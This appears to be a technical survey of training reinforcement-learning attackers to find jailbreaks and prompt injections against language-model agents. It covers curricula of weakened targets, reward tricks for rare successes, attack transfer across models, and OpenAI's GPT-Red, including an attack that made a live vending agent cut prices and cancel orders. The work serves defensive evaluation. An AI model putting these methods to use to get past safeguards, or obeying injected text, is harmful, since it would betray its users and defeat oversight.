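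To calculate the reward, a tester needs the probability that the target assigns to a text another model wrote. This doesn't require access to the parameters, but a service that returns only the text of its replies is not enough. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page run by a mathematics video channel, Transluce used the bound on models with published parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The attackers found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. Schwettmann notes that such a search doesn't establish how often people would write these prompts, and that measuring this requires records of real use or simulated users.

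The same lab still found bulk testing useful. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, used two search methods. One generated a large volume of prompts and tested them all, while the other gradually altered prompts toward a chosen behaviour.

### Practising on weakened targets

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the ordinary reward and changes the target. The attacker trains first against a version of the target that rarely refuses harmful requests, then against progressively less weakened versions, and finally against the original. The six versions, including the original, are separated by equal steps.

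At each training step, the attacker writes 64 prompts for one behaviour, and a judge scores the target's response to each from 0 to 100. A second judge sets the score to zero if the prompt is not a genuine request, for example because it already contains part of the answer. If the average score for the 64 prompts reaches 60, training moves to the next harder version of the target. Otherwise the target stays the same. Once the attacker reaches the original target, it trains against it for the rest of its 400 steps.

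The curriculum against KataGo relied on early versions that its developers had published. Here, the researchers can create as many intermediate targets as they need and control the gaps between them. In tests on one behaviour, the size of the gap mattered. With only two steps between the weakest target and the original, all three training runs reached the original but then failed against it. Five and ten steps both worked. When the attacker moved to the next target at an average of 20, one run of three got stuck before the end. Any threshold from 40 to 90 worked, although the attacker took nearly twice as long to reach the original at 90 as at 60.

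As in Go, the attacker can adapt during training. In one run, its prompts changed from openly adversarial scenarios to requests that looked more legitimate as the target became harder to persuade. Separate runs tended to find similar strategies, so repeating the training may add little coverage. Removing the KL penalty did not hurt the scores, but the attacker's prompts lost nearly all their randomness in two of three runs.

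A tester must be able to modify the target's parameters to create the weakened versions. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* also uses a second model in which the failure is common, but to estimate a failure rate rather than to train an attacker.

### Behaviours with no success in 5,000 attempts

Burzyński and colleagues compared the curriculum with the propensity bound and with direct training on the original target. They chose behaviours that an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed to produce in about 5,100 attempts each, which by the rule of three puts that attacker's success rate below about 0.06%. The weakened target also had to show the behaviours readily, which excluded any that the target can't perform.

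The attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The targets were Google's Gemma 4 31B, with and without a reasoning step before it answers, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each cell of the table lists success rates for four behaviours, in the same order across the row, and each rate is the average of three training runs. An attempt succeeded only if the original target's response met every criterion of the rubric.

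| Target | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no reasoning | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 10% | 0.4%, 0.9%, 12%, 50% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3%, 5%, 11%, 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0, 16%, 0 | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0, 0 | 26%, 33%, 59%, 61% |

Direct training scored zero in 11 of the 12 settings, and in those 11 none of the 768 test attempts earned even partial credit. The curriculum had the highest average in all 12, but its results varied widely. Its lowest figures, 0.3% and 0.4%, represent two or three successes in 768 attempts, and some runs produced none. On one behaviour it averaged 12%, with individual runs ranging from 0 to 26%.

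The figures for gpt-oss-120b are probably too high, because the same model also served as the judge. Five other models all scored a sample of its responses more strictly than it did, but most of them scored Gemma's responses more leniently.

Another comparison suggests that the curriculum helps only when successes are rare. The researchers also trained attackers against gpt-oss-120b on the four behaviours they had selected as difficult for Gemma. On three of them, direct training succeeded between 86% and 91% of the time, slightly more often than the curriculum. Direct training never succeeded on the fourth, where the curriculum succeeded 71% of the time.

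### Several behaviours at once

The ranking changed when Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight behaviours together and tested it on 39 others. In this version of the curriculum, each behaviour has its own sequence of targets, and training on that behaviour moves to the next target when the scores for it are high enough.

| Average success on held-out behaviours | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
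|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The results differ partly because the two experiments measure different things. The single-behaviour test contains only cases chosen for their difficulty, while the 39 held-out behaviours include easy ones, so an attacker can have the highest average without being better at finding rare failures. But this can't explain why the propensity bound went from almost no success to the best result.

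One reason may be that many of the attackers refused to write prompts. Qwen3.5-9B is a chat model with safety training, and it often declines to help test another model. A refusal is an invalid input, so an attacker that always refuses is in the same position as one that writes random strings for the adder. Before direct training, the researchers gave the attacker preparatory training, which cut its refusals on a separate set of harmful requests from 91.8% to 1.6%. Without this preparation, the attacker frequently learned nothing from direct training on a single behaviour. The other two methods started from the unprepared model.

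The curriculum can overcome this problem because the weakest target complies with most requests. If only three of the 64 attempts in a group are genuine requests and the rest are refusals, those three are likely to get a reward and the refusals get nothing, so training favours genuine requests from the start. With the propensity bound, the attacker never stopped refusing in 40 of 48 single-behaviour runs, and none of those 40 achieved a full success. In every run on several behaviours, the attacker stopped refusing and succeeded at least half the time.

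Burzyński and colleagues tested whether refusals or small groups explained why the propensity bound had failed in all three runs on one behaviour, where the curriculum reached 61%. First, they started the propensity-bound attacker from the prepared model. Its refusals disappeared, but only one of three runs had any success, at 7.8%. Next, they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the number of attempts per step in the successful runs on several behaviours. The attackers still refused at least 97% of the time and never succeeded, though two of these three runs had only 100 training steps. Neither refusals nor small groups alone therefore account for the failure.

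On three of the four behaviours chosen for gpt-oss-120b, at least 86% of the single-behaviour attackers' propensity-bound attempts drew a reply that earned partial credit, but at most 0.1% drew a complete one.

The reward may have been too flat. The version in these experiments also draws a response from the target, and the reward is the higher of the two responses' values, minus a constant. With λ = 1.1, an outright refusal by the target is worth −110, so the helper's response makes no difference unless it is worth more than that. The logarithm of *p*/*q* is summed over every token. If the helper's response is 1,000 tokens long and the target assigns each token a slightly lower probability than the helper does, so that the logarithm averages −0.11, the total is −110, which cancels the whole value of a perfect score. All the attempts in a group could then earn the same reward, as they do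 with a pass-or-fail signal. Transluce's earlier set-up counted at most 64 tokens. Neither of the two tests examined this possibility, but the method was sensitive to its settings. Of 17 trial runs with different settings on one behaviour, 15 had no success, one succeeded 0.8% of the time and the best succeeded 20% of the time.

Training on several behaviours may help with both problems by providing a *natural curriculum*, as Transluce researchers hypothesised in 2025. The attacker earns rewards early on easy behaviours, and what it learns from them, beginning with not refusing, carries over to harder ones. The results of direct training on gpt-oss-120b fit this hypothesis. Training on one behaviour at a time failed for three of the four difficult behaviours, but an attacker trained on a mixture succeeded on 56.4% of its attempts at behaviours it had never practised. On Gemma, where fewer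 behaviours were easy at the start, two of the three direct runs had almost no success. A more decisive test would be to remove the easy behaviours from the mixture and see whether the attacker still learns the difficult ones.

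## Prompt injection against frontier models: what to do when every attempt fails

An AI agent reads web pages, emails and other text written by strangers while it works for its user. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger plants an instruction in that text, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out.

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands that, for example, send an email or transfer money. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) explain in *David vs. Goliath* that this helps a tester because a program can check, with little compute and the same result every time, whether a forbidden tool call took place. Chatbot replies are harder to test because it is often debatable whether a reply is harmful, and an attacker can learn to fool the model that judges it.

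The pass-or-fail signal is clean but gives little guidance. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramer (2026) point out that the agent has to call a specific tool with the right parameters, so making it more compliant in general may not bring the attacker closer to success. A score of 0 can also mean that the agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions and failed. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) gave agents the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user, and on the AgentDojo benchmark GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%.

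### Making the most of scarce successes

Wen and colleagues call their method RL-Hammer. With plain GRPO, their 8-billion-parameter attacker reached about 60% success against an undefended model of the same size, but its success rate stayed near zero against models trained to resist injection. Training on the undefended model first and then switching to GPT-4o didn't help, because by then the attacker had settled on approaches that failed on GPT-4o. Midway through training on the undefended model, however, it had occasionally found approaches that also worked on a robust one.

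RL-Hammer therefore trains on an easy and a robust target at the same time. Each attempt runs against both and earns

$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if both targets fail}\\ \alpha&\text{if only the robust target fails}\\ 1-\alpha&\text{if only the easy target fails}\\ 0&\text{if neither fails.}\end{cases}$$

Early in training, nearly all the reward comes from the easy target. If an approach also works on the robust target, it earns more reward than the others, and training reinforces it. On InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, this method raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to 98%. For GPT-5, Wen and colleagues added GPT-5-mini as an easier target and reached 72%. An attacker trained against GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5 succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-5-mini and never on GPT-5.

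Joint training stops working if the attacker learns to beat the easy target every time before it has ever beaten the robust one. With α = 0.5, every attempt in a group then earns 0.5, so every advantage is zero. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded a case like this in *Heads of Security*, where they used RL-Hammer to test a defence that limits how much a model attends to untrusted text. The attacker's success rate in training was 100% on the easy target and 0% on the main target, a defended 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

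PISmith, which Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, introduced in March 2026, uses a single target and changes the learning rule. They found that plain GRPO fails in two ways when successes are scarce. The attacker fixates on the first few attacks that happen to work and stops exploring, and the many failures drown out the few successes. PISmith measures how scarce successes are with

$$u=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}\right),$$

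where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. It multiplies the advantage of each success by $1+4u$ and leaves the failures alone. If one attempt in a group of 15 succeeds, plain GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.7, which exactly balances the combined −3.7 of the 14 failures. PISmith raises the 3.7 to about 16.7. It also pays a bonus for randomness in the attacker's writing, up to ten times as large when successes are rare. The bonus stops once the writing is random enough, because otherwise the attacker drifts into incoherent text. Like RL-Hammer, PISmith drops the KL penalty.

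The researchers tested both changes on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, across 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks. Plain GRPO succeeded on 5% of single attempts. Adding only the extra weight on successes raised this to 9%, adding only the exploration bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. RL-Hammer succeeded on 48%. The extra weight did little by itself because the attacker stopped exploring before it had found much to learn from.

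### From few successes to none

Neither method helps with a cold start, when no attempt has succeeded yet. PISmith multiplies the advantage of successful attempts, which has no effect until there is one. The exploration bonus still changes the attacker, but doesn't steer it toward attacks that work.

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues reported this situation in *Climbing the Hill*, where they attacked two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. The researchers could query the models but could not see their parameters or output probabilities, so they could use neither weakened copies of the target nor the propensity bound. The reward was strictly pass or fail.

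The attacker was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The benchmark was AgentDyn, which has 60 simulated agent tasks and 560 injection cases across shopping, daily life and the code-hosting site GitHub. The attacker trained on the 180 GitHub cases and then made ten attempts at each of the 560. PISmith and RL-Hammer, trained directly on either target, had no success in 5,600 attempts.

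That result depends on the set-up. Shilov and colleagues trained an RL-Hammer attacker against GPT-5.6-Luna on InjecAgent, and it succeeded 36% of the time. They used a simpler benchmark than Yin and colleagues did, and counted any first call to the attacker's tool as a success. Their easy partner, GPT-OSS-20B, was also stronger than the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Yin and colleagues used. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which change mattered most.

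### Choosing the next target

The PISmith paper had said that a target's difficulty "cannot be easily adjusted during training". Six months later, some of the same researchers got around this by changing the target. Their procedure needs a list of candidate models, ranked by robustness, and works as follows:

1. Freeze the current attacker and test it on the candidates, using the training cases.
2. If it ever succeeds against the final target, choose that one. Otherwise, choose the most robust candidate against which it sometimes succeeds. If there is none, stop and report failure.
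3. Train the attacker on the chosen target with PISmith.
4. If that was the final target, finish. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the newly trained attacker.

The attacker, its instructions, the training cases and the learning rule stay the same throughout. As written, the procedure could keep using the same intermediate model forever if training on it never led to success on a harder model, so the tester also needs a rule for when to give up.

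The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded and the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts did.

| Final target | Trained on, in order | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Luna only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% |
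| GPT-5.6-Terra | Terra only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

These figures include the 180 cases used for training. Of the other 380 cases, the three-stage attacker succeeded within ten attempts on about 93% against Luna and 39% against Terra, so most of its ability carried over to new domains. On AgentDojo, where it had never trained, its success rate against Terra was 29.9% within ten attempts.

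Against Terra, the attacker evidently succeeded reliably in some cases and had little or no chance in the rest. If every case had the same 18.3% chance per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded in about 87% of cases, rather than the observed 45%.

Both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are easier to attack than Luna, so ordering targets from easy to hard is not enough. In one case that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini had learned a crude approach of the kind robust models are trained to reject, while the one trained on GPT-5-nano had found a subtler approach that the later stages refined. Prakash and Buvanesh's extra-small graphs failed for a similar reason.

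The preliminary test, run before any training on Terra, shows why the middle stage mattered. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts at the GitHub cases. After training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, or about 34, spread over 11 of the 180 cases. About 6% of its groups of ten attempts were therefore useful. At that rate, ten passes through the training cases, PISmith's default, would produce about 110 useful groups even if the attacker never improved. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, 80 useful groups were enough for nine in ten runs to learn.

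A score of zero in the test doesn't prove that training would be useless. By the rule of three, 1,800 failures put the success rate below about 0.17%, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be exactly zero. After the direct stage against Terra, the GPT-5-nano attacker succeeded on 1.2% of attempts at the same GitHub cases, so it had learned something. It may have found a success late in training, in which case a longer stage might have improved the attacker much more.

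The evidence for the procedure is also narrower than it appears in the table. Yin and colleagues report preliminary scores for the stage against Terra but not for the choice between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano. They give one result per sequence, although Burzyński and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs of their own curriculum. The three-stage attacker also had more training in total than the two-stage one.

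Prakash and Buvanesh avoided choosing a sequence by training on an equal mix of graphs of every available size, including sizes that were too easy to help on their own. The model learned to solve the largest graphs. The equivalent here would be to train the attacker against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra together, which Yin and colleagues did not try. This would avoid a bad choice of first target, but a large share of the queries would go to models from which the attacker could no longer learn.

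### Attacks that work on other models

Yin and colleagues then tested the three-stage attacker on six models it had never trained against.

| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts | Untrained attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a defence against injection | 49.0% | 87.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
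| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 0% |

The last column shows random probing with the untrained attacker. It failed in all 5,600 attempts against each of five models, so a tester who relied on it would have found nothing wrong with them.

The attacker's success on new models shows that the same attacks work across models, which points to a shared weakness more than to a general skill at attacking models. The attacker's instructions contain the user's task, the injected task and the place where the text will appear, but not the identity of the target. It also never sees the target's response, so it writes the same distribution of attacks for every model and cannot adapt to a new one. Its success on new cases does show some skill, since it has to fit its text to each task.

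Attacks transfer to some models much better than to others. The attacker that Wen and colleagues trained on GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1% on GPT-5 and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Shilov and colleagues sent the same 100 attacks from one attacker to several models, 91 succeeded on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but none did on GPT-5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. As they note, a low score in such a test doesn't establish that a model would withstand an attacker trained against it. The KataGo attacker's low win rates against other Go programs were misleading in the same way.

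These results also complicate the instruction to choose the "most robust" candidate, because robustness doesn't follow a single scale. The attacker trained with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-5, 29% on GPT-5-mini, and only 6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker trained on the much smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded 36% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most useful intermediate target is one that shares weaknesses with the next target, and testing the frozen attacker measures this overlap more directly than a general ranking does.

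Training against a different target sometimes works better than training against the real one. Shilov and colleagues trained one attacker against GPT-OSS-20B with their own defence and another against the same model with an older defence. When both were tested against the new defence, the attacker trained on it succeeded 3% of the time, and the one trained on the older defence succeeded 10% of the time. They suggest this is probably because the first attacker received too few rewards, since only 3.2% of its training attempts worked on the main target.

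An attacker that transfers is also a better starting point for more training. When Yin and colleagues continued training on Muse Spark 1.2, success within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The resulting attacker reached 73.9% on the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which it had not trained on and which Meta says is more resistant to injection. The attacker from before this extra training reached only 22.0% on 1.3, so a developer who tests a new version only with attacks that predate the previous version's release could miss most of the vulnerability.

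None of these success rates measures coverage. Wen and colleagues found that each RL-Hammer attacker tended to settle on one pattern, so a tester could reuse the same text around any instruction without the attacker. Separate training runs found different patterns. Rewarding variety raised the variety scores but mostly produced superficial changes, such as different capitalisation or an irrelevant opening question.

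### The cost, and what to do without a stepping stone

PISmith's standard training run on document tasks made ten passes over 100 cases, with 15 attempts per case on each pass, for a total of 15,000 queries. RL-Hammer used about 30,000, half of them to the easy partner. Methods that search separately for an attack on each case need no training, but the one that used the fewest queries in the comparison still took about 44 per case, while a trained attacker made ten attempts. Even counting PISmith's training queries, the trained attacker uses fewer queries in total after about 440 cases. It also found far more failures than that search method, which succeeded on only 16% of cases.

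A curriculum repeats the training at every stage. With the same settings and 180 cases, each stage would take 27,000 queries and three stages would take 81,000. In an agent benchmark, each query is a whole task with several tool calls. Wen and colleagues add that a provider may notice so many attacks and block the account. The preliminary test takes 1,800 attempts, about 7% of the queries in one stage, so it is worth running first.

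Yin and colleagues did not train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, because of the cost. Their attacker already succeeded against Sol on 7.3% of cases in ten attempts. On the GitHub cases, 7.9% of single attempts succeeded, about four times the rate at the start of training against Terra. The method therefore seems able to work against Sol, though nobody has yet shown this.

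The procedure can't begin if the untrained attacker never succeeds against any candidate model, and it can't continue if the next model is too much harder to attack. In either case, a tester may be able to make an easier version of the target by changing its settings. Nellessen and Kachman did this in a related problem, where the attacker talks to the agent directly. They trained the attacker against two copies of one model, one of which had extra instructions to watch for security threats. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate rose from 1.7% to 67.0%. Part of that gain came from a judge model that gave partial credit for coherent strategies. Without the judge, the rate reached 58.5%.

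Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it acts, is another possible setting, but its effect varies. One of Shilov and colleagues' attackers succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B at low effort and 47% at medium. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 48.4% of cases against Terra at low effort and 43.6% at high, so lowering Terra's effort would have been little use as a first step.

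In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramer use a learned reward that compares candidate attacks, so the attacker can learn even when every attempt fails. The paper reports a 21.88% attack success rate on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where fixed templates never succeeded. Like any proxy reward, this one works only if it favours attempts that are closer to causing the tool call the attacker wants.

If none of these options works, the tester still can't conclude that the target is safe. By the rule of three, PISmith's 5,600 failed attempts against Luna imply a success rate below about 0.05%, but only for that attacker. Another attacker, which started from the same 4-billion-parameter model but trained on GPT-5-nano first, succeeded in two-thirds of its attempts.

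## GPT-Red: attacker and defender trained together

The attackers that beat GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra trained against frozen models and never saw how those models replied. OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red, reads the target's replies and revises its attack. Its targets, called *defenders* because they train alongside it, learn to resist its attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe the method in *GPT-Red* (July 2026). Training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which they say makes it the largest published safety run of its kind.

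GPT-Red trains mostly on two kinds of prompt injection. Indirect injections are planted in what an agent reads, and direct ones are user messages that try to override the developer's higher-priority instructions. GPT-Red also trains on *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to help with requests it should refuse.

### One round of training

A round of training on an agent task works as follows:

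1. A program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may write, for example one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender send private data to a stranger.
3. The attacker writes drafts and tries them on the defender, then submits one as its final attack.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the final attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
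5. The program inserts a valid attack into the defender's work and lets the defender continue from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was meant to make it do. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The results of the drafts don't count towards the reward. The defender runs again in step 5, so a draft that worked once by luck probably won't work then. The attacker therefore needs an input that is likely to make the defender fail, and it can estimate that likelihood by repeating a draft. In one published example, the defender had to sort messages by fixed rules. The attacker wrote a short program that sent five versions of a draft five times each. Four versions made the defender fail every time, and the fifth did so only once. The attacker submitted one of the four.

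On agent tasks, the attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. If the attacker were rewarded whenever the defender failed to complete the user's task, it could succeed by garbling the search result.

### Why GPT-Red starts from GPT-5.5

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the parameters of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, which could already write plausible emails and search results and use the tools for testing drafts. The KataGo attacker started from a random network, but GPT-Red could not have, because such a network would almost never write a plausible email or search result and could not use the tools.

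It also succeeded often enough to learn from the results. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that human attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well when it wrote a single attack without testing drafts. If every attempt had a 13% chance of success, even a group of eight would contain both a success and a failure about two-thirds of the time. GPT-Red therefore probably never faced a cold start, at least against the several older models among its defenders, which also included the more robust GPT-5.5.

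The training mix also included ordinary tasks in areas such as instruction following and honesty, to preserve the skills that GPT-Red had inherited.

### Keeping attacks valid

Most of the tasks come from the collection OpenAI uses to train its production models. The researchers interrupt a task where the agent reads something from an outside source, and let the attacker edit that content. The setting is therefore as realistic as the original task, and the attacker only has to supply one piece of text or, in some cases, an image.

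The main safeguard is the fixed insertion point. A real attacker might control a web page that the agent visits, but not the search tool or the user's instruction file. GPT-Red can change only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and the program inserts its text at that point. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the tool's normal output format. Programs and language models then reject attacks that break the rules.

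Other tasks need other checks. An attacker that replaces an image in a document has to preserve the facts the user's task depends on. In jailbreak tasks, the checks reject conversations that no user would plausibly have. They also reject requests to translate forbidden material that the attack already contains, or to make some other superficial change to it, because the defender's answer would give the user nothing new.

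GPT-Red gets a zero for invalid attacks so that training doesn't reinforce attacks that succeed by changing something a real adversary could not touch. A zero could not have taught the adder's attacker to write valid questions, but GPT-Red can already write valid attacks. Wallace and colleagues judged the checks highly effective after inspecting examples, though they give no error rate. OpenAI later revised the grading of its direct-injection tests to make it harder to exploit.

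### What the attacker sees

The final reward for prompt injection depends on whether a valid attack succeeded. For jailbreaks, it is a graded score for how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. But GPT-Red receives much more information than this reward while testing drafts.

Before writing its first draft, the attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. After each draft, it can see the defender's response, and sometimes the full record of what the defender did. It often also receives the log-likelihoods of the defender's tokens, which measure how likely the defender was to produce them. If two drafts both fail, but the defender was almost certain to decline the first and nearly as likely to comply with the second as to decline it, the second is the better one to develop. Judge models can add feedback too. The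 attackers that Yin and colleagues trained had none of this information.

GPT-Red has no access to the defender's parameters, but it has more information than most outsiders would, since many commercial services return only the text of a reply.

### Refining a draft or starting again

Testing several drafts before submitting one makes rewards more frequent, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of queries needed per success. Suppose one draft in 500 works, and works reliably. An attacker that submits its first draft succeeds 0.2% of the time. If it tests 50 unrelated drafts and submits the best, it succeeds almost 10% of the time, but it uses 50 times as many queries, so it gets no more successes per query. To save queries, the attacker has to use what it learned from earlier drafts to improve later ones.

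Wallace and colleagues tested whether it can do this, using an attacker that had no training for the task. The attacker, an internal model that does not refuse harmful requests, tried to make a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its developer. In one condition, it made *N* independent attempts. In the other, it made *N* attempts in sequence and saw the result of each before writing the next. They counted a case as a success if at least one of the *N* attempts worked.

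More queries helped in both conditions. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded in more cases, and its advantage was clearest with many queries. The independent attempts all come from the same distribution, which makes them a form of random probing, so adaptive search beat random probing even though the attacker's parameters never changed. If the target's failures had been scattered at random, like the errors of the unluckier adder, earlier drafts would not have helped. The result suggests that the failures share some structure, though it comes from one attacker on one family of tasks.

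Training increases the advantage. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries.

### One defender or many

In smaller experiments on direct injection, the attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones later. Because the defender improves along with the attacker, the attacker faces increasingly difficult targets without anyone having to design a curriculum. Training against a changing defender could also make the attacker forget older skills, but this does not seem to have happened. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender.

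When the researchers trained only the attacker, it learned to beat the defender it practised on but did worse against others. It was also more likely to settle on a few strategies. Similarly, attacks in Tava's small experiment narrowed more when the target never changed.

In preliminary runs, the attacker often still settled on a narrow class of attacks when a single defender was trained alongside it. Wallace and colleagues had more success with many defenders, especially ones that were robust to different types of attack. No single approach works against all of them, so the attacker benefits from using its first drafts to find the current defender's weaknesses.

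The researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. These attacks did not always work, which fits the idea that the attacker tailors them to each defender, but some may have failed only because the other defender was more robust. The report also gives no figures for the attacker-only and single-defender runs, so the size of the benefit from adding defenders is unclear.

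Training against a learning attacker also helped the defenders. On held-out tests of direct injection, they improved faster and became more robust than defenders trained against a frozen attacker, even when the frozen attacker could refine its drafts.

### Results against people and GPT-5.5

In the competition scenarios, which it had not trained on, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Part of this gap comes from being able to test drafts, since GPT-5.5 also did much better than the humans once it could do the same. The rest of the gap, which is GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5, comes from training.

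Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than human attackers in every respect, because people may find scenarios or types of attack that it misses. The comparison could not measure this human strength because it fixed the scenarios in advance. However, GPT-Red has found at least one new type of failure. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in OpenAI's simulations GPT-Red discovered injected instructions that spread from one agent to another.

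In a second comparison, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten tasks. Each attacker could choose the order of the tasks and apply what it learned on one to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

The researchers also tested GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one system, but it shows that failures found in simulation can also occur in use.

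### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6 and then to test the trained model. In the competition scenarios, the attack success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports a rate of 0.05% for direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. It found no loss of general ability. It also found no increase in needless refusals, which would have been an easy way to lower both rates.

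The 84% and 4% figures measure different things, so the difference between them isn't a fall in the attack success rate. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack. The 4% for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines as successful attacks divided by queries to the target. An attacker that fails with 24 drafts and succeeds with the 25th in every scenario would score 100% on the first measure and 4% on the second.

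A low rate could also mean that the target has memorised its training examples. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area out of training, along with the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best case. These results show that the resistance extends to attacks and tasks that GPT-5.6 had not seen, but they aren't an estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use, because the tests favour attacks that had worked before.

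But the same attacker wrote the attacks for both training and testing. If GPT-Red never tries a particular approach, GPT-5.6 is neither trained to resist it nor tested on it, so its score could approach 100% while it remains vulnerable to that approach.

Attacks written by people provide a more independent check. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, and the one apparent success was a grading error. But people wrote those attacks for older models, and fixed attacks go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on OpenAI's set of known attacks through connected services such as email, but GPT-Red, which can adapt its drafts, still succeeded on 3.77% of its indirect queries.

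GPT-Red's parameters did not change after GPT-5.6 had learned to resist it, so its own adaptation was limited. In Go, the nine-round defence held up at high search only against attackers that had not trained against it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to keep its skills from malicious users. Outsiders therefore can't continue its training, but they can train other attackers against the same models.

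Yin and colleagues did this with the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red:

| Target | GPT-Red, per query | Attacker of Yin and colleagues, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% |

The attacker in the right-hand column learned only from pass or fail, but it trained on both targets. The two groups used different tasks, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap. The table still shows that a target can be vulnerable to another attacker even if GPT-Red rarely succeeds against it. GPT-Red's success rates also do not reliably rank the targets by how hard they are to attack. GPT-Red succeeded slightly more often against Sol than against the two smaller models, whereas Yin and colleagues found Sol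 the hardest of the three to attack.

### GPT-6 and outside tests

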